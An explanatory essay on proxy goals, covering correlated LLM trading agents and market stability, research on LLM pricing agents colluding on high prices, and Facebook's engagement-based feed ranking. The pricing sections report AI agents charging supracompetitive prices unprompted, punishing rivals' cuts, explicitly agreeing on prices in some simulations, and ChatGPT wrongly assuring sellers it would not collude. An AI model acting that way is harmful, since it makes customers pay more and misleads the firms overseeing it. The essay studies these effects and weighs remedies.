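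Central banks are building their own simulator. *Project Logos* (2026) is a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which central banks own), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compares their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions, to find out what makes the models' choices more or less alike. BIS also plans to examine how stress amplifies shared behaviour and to test interventions. The project began in June 2026 and is due to produce a working prototype and a report, but it does not appear to have published any findings yet.

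### More capable models trade more alike

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions, and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. After they removed the response to mispricing, the remaining variation in the answers was more strongly correlated between more capable models. They measured capability by general scores, such as results on a test of knowledge and reasoning, not by skill in finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

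Correlation matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a crowd and shared mistakes do not. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's leftover and ρ the average correlation between traders. The variance of the average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for the average. If the models were independent, averaging 100 of them would cut the variance to about 0.0002. With the measured correlation, it stays just above 0.010, so averaging an unlimited number of these traders would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

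The evidence for this result is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues also accept that some of the leftover behaviour may be good judgement. Two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's warning will look correlated.

Similar behaviour at first benefited the market itself. Ross and colleagues tested three models separately, each alongside noise traders, and found that the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the model's share of the traders rose. When the model made all the trades, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an asset worth between 90 and 120. The errors differed because some models traded more boldly than others. Gemini ordered about 1.5 units for each point of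 mispricing, and Sonnet about 1.15.

Even traders who know an asset's value can destabilize its price by trading too aggressively. Suppose the models make up a share s of the traders, each orders λ units per point of mispricing, and the noise traders' orders cancel out. A gap G between value and price then becomes (1 − δλs)G in the next round. If δλs is 0.5, a gap of 20 shrinks to 10 and then 5. At 1.5, the price overshoots, and the gap goes from 20 to −10 to 5. At 2.5, the gap goes from 20 to −30 to 45 and keeps growing. The experiment produced nothing this extreme, but volatility did rise with the models' share when Ross and colleagues added harmless market commentary.

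The benefit disappeared when the commentary was false. Every agent read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the asset is worth 120 and trades at 100. An agent that takes 25% to 30% off the estimate gets 84 to 90, so it sells when it should buy. When all the traders were copies of the same model, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the asset's true value, compared with 100% under the harmless commentary.

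This experiment is close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous and never stopped, and they told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions. Real news is usually more mixed. But if a false report misled one widely used model, it could mislead many traders at once, and none of them would look unusual on its own.

### Agents that do not copy the crowd

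Some evidence suggests, however, that language models herd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding test originally run on financial professionals. Each participant has some private information and can see what others have done. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants disregard what they know and copy those before them, appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's.

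This finding and the low pricing errors that Ross and colleagues found under accurate information suggest that language models could make some markets calmer. A bubble needs buyers who pay more than they think an asset is worth because everyone else is buying, and these models seem less prone to that than people.

Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy one another, so their result does not settle the central banks' question. Models with similar training can make the same trade without copying, because each reads the same news and draws the same conclusion. Using agents that rely on their own analysis is therefore no protection if they all reach the same conclusions.

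### Automatic rules that sell together

Similar opinions among AI agents may matter less than similar safety rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage the savings of many ordinary investors across 20 large American shares. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli sets the correlation between their opinions to match measurements of real language models, including Ross and colleagues' measurement.

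Each simulated agent assesses the shares, adjusts its client's portfolio and runs a daily risk check. Half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target. Thirty percent cut the client's risky holdings in half once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from a peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big market move, which adds to trading at the worst time. Each rule is reasonable for the client it protects, much like the pauses that share dealers programmed into their systems before 2010.

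Kohli measures the five-day fall in the market caused by the agents' own trading, and reports the level exceeded in only 1% of periods. This loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It was roughly one and a half to two times the loss caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which used the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

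Concentration on a single provider did not increase these market-wide falls. An agent usually sells one share to buy another that it rates more highly, so shared opinions mostly move money between shares. They can cause crowding in a few popular shares, but a market-wide fall requires agents to reduce their risky holdings all at once, which the risk rules make them do.

Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents holding 5% of the market and one provider serving about 80% of them.

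| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | +0.2% (no measurable effect) |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Spread trades, a cap and different settings together | −63% |

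Varying the settings helps because agents with different volatility targets sell on different days. The best remedy depended on the rule. With volatility targets, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. With the 15% loss rule, slower trading cut it by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and its cap applied on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when the same cap was used alone.

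The number of providers did matter when false information reached only one provider's agents. It pushed the market down by 1.05% when that provider was dominant, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider's agents, the fall was about the same regardless of the number of providers.

### Can a simulation predict a real market?

Nobody has yet been able to compare these forecasts with a real market full of AI agents. Kohli notes that large-scale data on such agents' trades do not yet exist, and all of Ross and colleagues' market results come from simulations.

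The available checks on Kohli's simulated market are weaker than they look. The market resembles the real one in its volatility and sudden large moves, but this is expected because Kohli builds it from actual share returns between 1990 and 2022. Adding agents with 15% of the market raises yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so we can't use ordinary volatility figures to judge whether the simulated agents behave like real ones. Kohli also devised a warning index that explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses in economies held back for testing. The same simulator generated those economies, so this tests the index only on simulated data.

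Kohli's replays of past crises may count some of the damage twice. In the replay of 2020, agents with a tenth of the market deepen the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. But the real price falls of 2020 already include forced selling by people and programs, and the agents would presumably have replaced some of those sellers.

Results also depend on how the simulator turns orders into prices. In Kohli's main version, the second million dollars of selling moves the price less than the first, so a cascade weakens as it grows. When Kohli made the price change proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent a risk rule, the tail loss rose from about 3% with agents at 5% of the market to over 10% with agents at 20%. The combined remedy was much less sensitive to modeling choices, with reductions of 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. The direction of the remedy's effect is more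 reliable than any forecast of how far a market will fall.

Neither simulator could have reproduced the flash crash. Kohli's simulator advances one day at a time, and the crash took minutes. The market maker in the other simulator never withdraws, and neither design has fast traders who resell what they have just bought. Real investors might also learn to anticipate the agents, and this could soften or worsen a fall.

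Still, the mechanism in Kohli's model has parallels in real markets, and it does not require language models. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a formula for selling as prices fell. In the autumn of 2026, the Bank of England's committee saw signs in South Korea that funds that borrow to magnify returns and must rebalance after price moves can deepen a fall in share prices.

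### Proposed safeguards

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". The FSB cannot make law, so its practices would serve as guidance for firms and national regulators. Better controls within each firm would help more with an agent that malfunctions or deviates from its instructions than with agents that work as intended but all sell together.

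Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. This would address the omission, but "do not destabilise the market" is itself a vague goal, and someone would have to choose a proxy measure for it. The obvious choice is the agent's share of trading volume, which the fund's program limited in 2010. A voluntary rule would also probably not last, because a firm whose agent holds back when prices fall may lose money to firms whose agents sell first.

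Using a wider range of models is a popular idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, recommends drawing them from several models and combining them with conventional programs, because shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". This is sensible advice for one firm, but it may not help the market as a whole. Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies can be just as alike, and Kohli found no reduction in general selling. Diversity is most useful against a fault or an attack at a single provider.

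Breeden also raises the possibility of a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. Existing circuit breakers halt trading for everyone once prices have fallen far enough. A switch aimed at AI traders could act earlier, but regulators would have to know which orders came from agents, and whether those agents were causing the fall or buying as prices fell. In the experiment with accurate information, language models pulled the price back to its true value, so turning them off would have made matters worse.

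Kohli's cap is a gentler version because it slows the agents' combined trading but leaves them in the market. It needs a running total across competing firms, which would not want to reveal their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each firm submit an encrypted sum, with random noise added to the total for privacy. In the simulation, this worked as well as exact figures when the total covered ten million clients. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise caused the cap to apply on an extra 23% of days.

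## Pricing agents told to maximise profit

"Maximise long-term profit" is easier to measure than "earn a good return without taking too much risk", but it leaves out the customers who pay the prices and competition law, which forbids rival sellers to agree on prices. In experiments, language models given this instruction often charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices higher than competition between the sellers would produce. They do this without being asked to and without any way to message each other. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, though they disagree about whether it always counts as collusion.

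### The pricing game

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on GPT-4 in charge of two competing products for 300 periods. They have kept adding to the work, most recently in August 2026. In each period both agents set a price at the same moment, and a formula works out how many units each one sells. For the first seller it is

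q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for people who buy neither product. A unit costs 1 to make. The agents never see the formula. They see both prices and their own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, plus the notes they wrote for themselves one period earlier.

The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither seller can raise its profit for the current period by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92, the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit.

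Each agent's top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Fish and her co-authors varied a few other lines of the prompt. One version repeated the point about profit and told the agent not to undermine it. The other allowed risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the version that mentioned lower prices. They were substantially higher with the version that only stressed profit, and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price.

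A lack of knowledge does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit-only prompt answered yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether undercutting a rival usually sells more. The researchers also told agents that early profit is better than late profit, which should have made them less willing to wait for the rewards of high prices. However, the average stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

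In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, using the profit-only prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive level.

### How two sellers hold a high price without agreeing

The formula gives these profits per period for two sellers, A and B:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
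| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.60 | 1.47 | 20.9 | 27.4 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.92 | 1.66 | 20.0 | 41.2 |

Suppose pricing agents A and B both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. If A raises its price to 1.60 and B doesn't, A earns a little less and B gains customers. If B also raises its price to 1.60, each earns 27.2. B could earn slightly more by staying at 1.47, but only until A returns to 1.47 and B's earnings fall back to 22.3. So B has a reason to match A's increase, and both then have a reason to try an even higher price.

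At a price of 1.92, B earns 33.8. It can earn 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66, a gain of 7.4. But if A responds by charging the competitive price from then on, B earns 11.5 less in every later period than it would have at 1.92. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next period. The cut is not profitable if δ is at least 7.4/(7.4 + 11.5), or about 0.39. A seller told to maximise long-term profit has a δ close to 1, so it keeps its price at 1.92, while one that maximises only today's profit has a δ of 0 and cuts.

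*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result that includes the probability ρ that A notices the cut. The threshold in the example becomes 7.4/(7.4 + 11.5ρ). If A notices only one cut in four, the threshold rises to 0.72, so B has to be much more patient. Extra sellers also raise it, because a seller that undercuts takes customers from several rivals at once. In a four-seller version of the game in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a cut raises one seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34, compared with 0.08 under competition, so the threshold is about 0.54.

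### Do the agents punish price cuts?

All this depends on B expecting A to respond. To find out whether such expectations affect GPT-4's prices, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one.

A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices, so the researchers also tested directly whether concern about price wars affects prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price again. Prices came out 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When they inserted plans to undercut the rival instead, prices came out 0.038 lower. Each replacement also wiped the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small compared with the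 gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars is only part of the explanation.

Fish and her co-authors also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and interpreted this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that a seller with no intent to punish does the same. In this game, a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 units for each unit a rival cuts. They found the same statistical pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current period.

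One test copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compares the rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. GPT-5.2 matched the cut, although matching about 37% of it would have maximised current profit. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The share in the long run is uncertain, because these sessions were shorter than the originals and prices were still falling at the end of two of them. The other eight pricing agents that ran on a prompt alone did not punish the rival's price cut. For most of them, multiplying the currency by ten changed the price relative to the competitive level, which suggests that they were choosing familiar-looking numbers and had no strategy towards the rival.

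Keppo and colleagues rightly argue that the cause of a high price doesn't matter to buyers, who pay it either way, but the cause does matter for the remedy. Tran and Yu trained small models against different scripted rivals and then paired each one with a copy of itself. Among the pairs that charged about twice their cost, some would have punished a price cut and others would have ignored it. A new seller could undercut the pairs that ignore cuts for as long as it liked, but the others would fight back.

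### Q-learning

Programs had learned to hold prices up before language models could. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, in the pricing game that Fish and her co-authors later borrowed. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, p), for every situation s (here, last period's prices) and every price p it might charge. The entry estimates all the profit, present and future, that will follow from that choice. After each period the program updates the entry it used:

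Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, the "max" term is the best entry available there, and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the entry for undercutting is 675, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The cut earns 41.2 but sets off a price war in which the best entry is 450. Although undercutting earned a high profit in that period, its entry falls to 0.85 × 675 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 450), or about 644.

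A Q-learning agent also tries random prices, less often over time, to learn what its rival will do. The evidence that agents punish price cuts is stronger for Q-learning than for language models. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its Q-learning rival cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money.

The drawback of Q-learning programs is that they need long training. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs until each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Few shops could afford the losses from that many mistakes. Fish and her co-authors consider language models the more realistic danger because they need no such training.

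Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji extended the idea to securities. In their simulations, several Q-learning traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Each trades less than it would under competition, so the price reveals less of that information and all of them profit. As Tran and Yu describe it, these traders punish each other when the market has little random trading. When it has more, they hold back because of a learning bias, in which a trader abandons an aggressive order after one unlucky result. In Tran and Yu's main version of that second market, the traders held back almost as much as a cartel would, even though rivals never reacted when one trader was forced to deviate.

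### Unequal sellers

Collusion is easiest between identical pricing agents, but real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues tested how such differences affect collusion, using agents built on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with ten runs for each condition. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one agent aimed only for current profit, and to 7% when one agent had no access to its rival's past prices.

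Prices were much higher when the researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, which is more than a monopolist would. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when the agents had unequal patience, and 42% above it when they had unequal data. Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models, but a mark-up that stays as high as 42% is hard to call "fragile".

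Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five agents, respectively. All these percentages are relative to 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the same demand formula can be used to calculate by how much.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
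|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents charged exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would. Five agents never settled on a stable price. The figure reported for them is the lowest price in the final period, so if anything it understates the collusion. Adding competitors reduces collusion here, but more slowly than the published percentages suggest.

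### Mixed models

If competing firms buy their pricing agents from different companies, the agents may fail to coordinate on high prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled into a stable pattern, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But when they paired a large and a small version of the same language model, prices were 21% above the competitive level.

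Lee ran the broadest test of mixed language models so far, with four sellers, 20 runs for each combination and the cheapest current model from each of four providers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a cartel would bring, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. The GPT agents captured none because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because they competed.

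Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The most collusive market was a mixture of Gemini and Claude, at 92%. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00 and then lowered it, but both models mostly stopped reacting after about 30 periods, so prices stayed high. Only the market with one agent from each provider was clearly closer to competition, with half of its runs ending near the competitive price. The results for individual pairs are uncertain because none remains significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

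The agent that kept prices high rarely gained the most. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek agents, Gemini's charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79, and DeepSeek's agents took more of the profit because their price was lower. A court looking for the seller that led prices up would find the one that gained less from the higher prices.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed. According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This pattern is consistent with collusion between the programs, which would require both stations to use the software.

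The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they had to infer it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The margins also can't show what the software was doing, because even software that learns nothing can discourage a rival from cutting prices if it reacts faster than a human manager. Still, the evidence comes from what real customers paid, unlike the evidence from any of the experiments with language models.

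### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. This is a much more familiar kind of case than the experiments, because people knowingly gave data to a single company. The agents in the pricing game share no data and see only prices that any shopper could see.

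The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025 and published its terms in the Federal Register in early 2026. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data it trains its models on must be at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The landlord Greystar and about two dozen other property companies agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million in separate lawsuits by renters.

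Keppo and colleagues present their unequal-data experiment as direct evidence for this kind of settlement. The experiment supports the general idea that sellers collude less when they see less, but it hid a rival's ordinary prices from one agent, and the settlement does not cover advertised rents. Hiding those too would make it harder for tenants to shop around. The same problem arises with German petrol stations, which must by law report price changes so that the public can compare them, because the data that helps drivers also helps rivals' pricing software.

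### Warnings, penalties and tests

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is contradictory. In Keppo and colleagues' test, this instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's prices to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. No firm would keep using an agent that earned so little profit. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban in 90 runs with several models. The firms in that study chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and colluded by dividing up the market. There, automatic penalties triggered by evidence of coordination cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

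*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared several remedies in the original pricing game, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit-only prompt. The agents charged 1.73 with no intervention, 1.58 when warned that someone was monitoring the market, and 1.51 when expected damages reduced each agent's profit as its overcharging accumulated. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47 had the largest effect, lowering the two agents' price to 1.33, slightly below the competitive price for that market. Each result comes from only seven runs. Setting the damages also requires knowing the competitive price, which a researcher can calculate from the formula but a regulator usually can't.

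A seller can't reliably find out whether its pricing agent will collude by asking it. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether letting it set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it assured them that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer in good faith and still end up overcharging. In vending simulations where agents can send each other messages, some have explicitly agreed on prices. In May 2026 a Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

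A useful test would put the agent in a simulated market with copies of itself and with other firms' agents, force a price cut and observe the response. This need not be expensive, since Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study. Covering the right conditions is harder. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that outcomes depend on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and updated their pricing occasionally, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A certificate for a model, or even for a model and its prompt, would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent will price in a particular shop. A firm whose agent keeps prices high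 also has no commercial reason to investigate why.

### State laws

US competition law generally prohibits coordinated pricing only when sellers have agreed to it, and two agents that track each other's prices have not made an agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price.

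Critics object that AB 325 is too vague. It does not limit "competitors' data" to private data, so a shared spreadsheet of advertised prices might count, and it does not say how much pressure amounts to coercion. They have a point about the definition, but using such an algorithm is not illegal unless someone proves a conspiracy or coercion. The vagueness matters more because the law also reduces what a claimant must allege to start a case, so a firm that did nothing wrong could face an expensive lawsuit. New York avoided part of the problem with a 2025 law that covers only rental housing.

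AB 325 has the opposite fault when applied to the agents in the pricing game, because it does not cover them. Two shops that each set up their own agent have neither conspired nor coerced anyone, even if both agents run on the same model. A law that covered them would have to drop the need for an agreement and ban something else. A ban on prices above the competitive level would require courts to work out that level for every product. A ban on agents that punish price cuts would be easier to define, but a shop that matches a rival's lower price is usually doing what competition law is meant to encourage. The court would therefore have to decide whether the agent cut its price by more than its own current profit justified, which is simple to measure in a copied market but very hard in a real one.

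## Facebook's feed and the goal of "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, made "meaningful social interactions" the goal of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the site. Unlike profit, the meaningfulness of a conversation cannot be measured directly, so Facebook used a proxy that gave points for comments, reactions and reshares. The publishers and political parties that supplied posts soon noticed that arguments produce plenty of all three.

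### The change of January 2018

Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to helping people interact. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour friends and family over public content and predict which posts people might want to discuss. His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompts lots of discussion. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so Facebook expected some gaming of the feed.

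Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company also had a less public reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people were writing fewer original posts. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. More comments would help with that problem even if users didn't find them meaningful.

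### How a post earned its place

Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal points system in which a like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook ranked posts to produce as many of these points as possible. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, explain that the software gave each post a single score for each user, every time that user refreshed the feed, and sorted the posts by score. It could use more than 10,000 signals to predict what the user would do. Without the many other adjustments, the score amounts to

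score = Σ (points for an action) × (chance that this user takes it).

Here are two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people, with no multipliers.

| Action | Points each | Family photograph | Angry argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 "love" = 100 | 40 "angry" = 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none | 10 reshares = 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 comments = 150 | 40 comments = 1,200 |
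| Total | | 450 points | 1,470 points |

The photograph gets twice as many actions as the argument, but the argument earns more than three times as many points. If the software predicted these rates correctly, an average user's score would be 0.45 for the photograph and 1.47 for the argument. The photograph would rank higher only if the multiplier for friends were more than about 3.3 times the multiplier for strangers.

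A furious comment earned a post as many points as a kind one. An "angry" click also counted in a post's favour, even though Zuckerberg had once encouraged a user to click it to show dislike. The score included "downstream" interaction, meaning the comments and shares that a post would probably attract as people passed it on. A post could rise in one person's feed because strangers who saw it after it was shared were likely to argue about it.

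A post's score had no upper limit. The average was a few hundred, but some posts scored as much as a billion, according to Merrill and Oremus. Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful, but this made no practical difference to a post with hundreds of millions of points.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting its posts about self-care and animals to spread. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

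Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80%, and that the team attributed this to the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policies to do better on Facebook.

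These reactions complete a feedback loop that can make the public angrier even if nobody involved wants that. A party posts an attack, people comment, and the ranking shows the post to more people. The party's staff see the numbers and write another attack. A rival that stays polite loses reach, so it has a reason to post attacks too.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs nasty campaigns may prefer to blame an algorithm for them. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed, and the clashes could explain much of the rise. The testimony is still useful evidence because parties in several countries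 described the incentive that the points system would be expected to create.

The change did some good. According to internal memos, posts from close contacts were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse, and Facebook's data scientists concluded that the harm from emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed the benefits of the rest of the change.

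### What staff proposed and what Facebook changed

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on the downstream part of the score. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, which Facebook measured with the points. Facebook was therefore judging a fix to its proxy measure by how the fix affected that same measure.

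Facebook's staff and managers also had a long dispute over how much weight the feed should give the "angry" reaction. People used it rarely, about 429 million times a week compared with 63 billion likes, but data scientists found in 2019 that it was much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed several times that year to reduce its weight. One of them later wrote that managers had chosen caution because they did not want to treat some emotions differently from others.

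Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes. After the "angry" weight went to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

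This fix left the larger incentive in place. In the invented example, it would lower the argument's total only from 1,470 to 1,270, because most of the points come from comments. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later changes also made news less visible.

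Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Stone's point gives good reason to doubt that the ranking caused most political hostility, but it does not answer the staff's finding that the ranking rewarded it. By spring 2020 Zuckerberg had heard the warnings and had made the wider fix conditional on its effect on engagement, so from then on the company accepted at least part of the harm.

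### The 2020 election experiments

The internal documents show what spread on Facebook, but not whether it changed anyone's politics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the normal one. The trial ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December.

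People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but that the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards their own, did not change significantly.

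Two companion experiments on Facebook found no measurable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%, according to a summary on Scimex, a science news site. Participants in that experiment also knew less about the news. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

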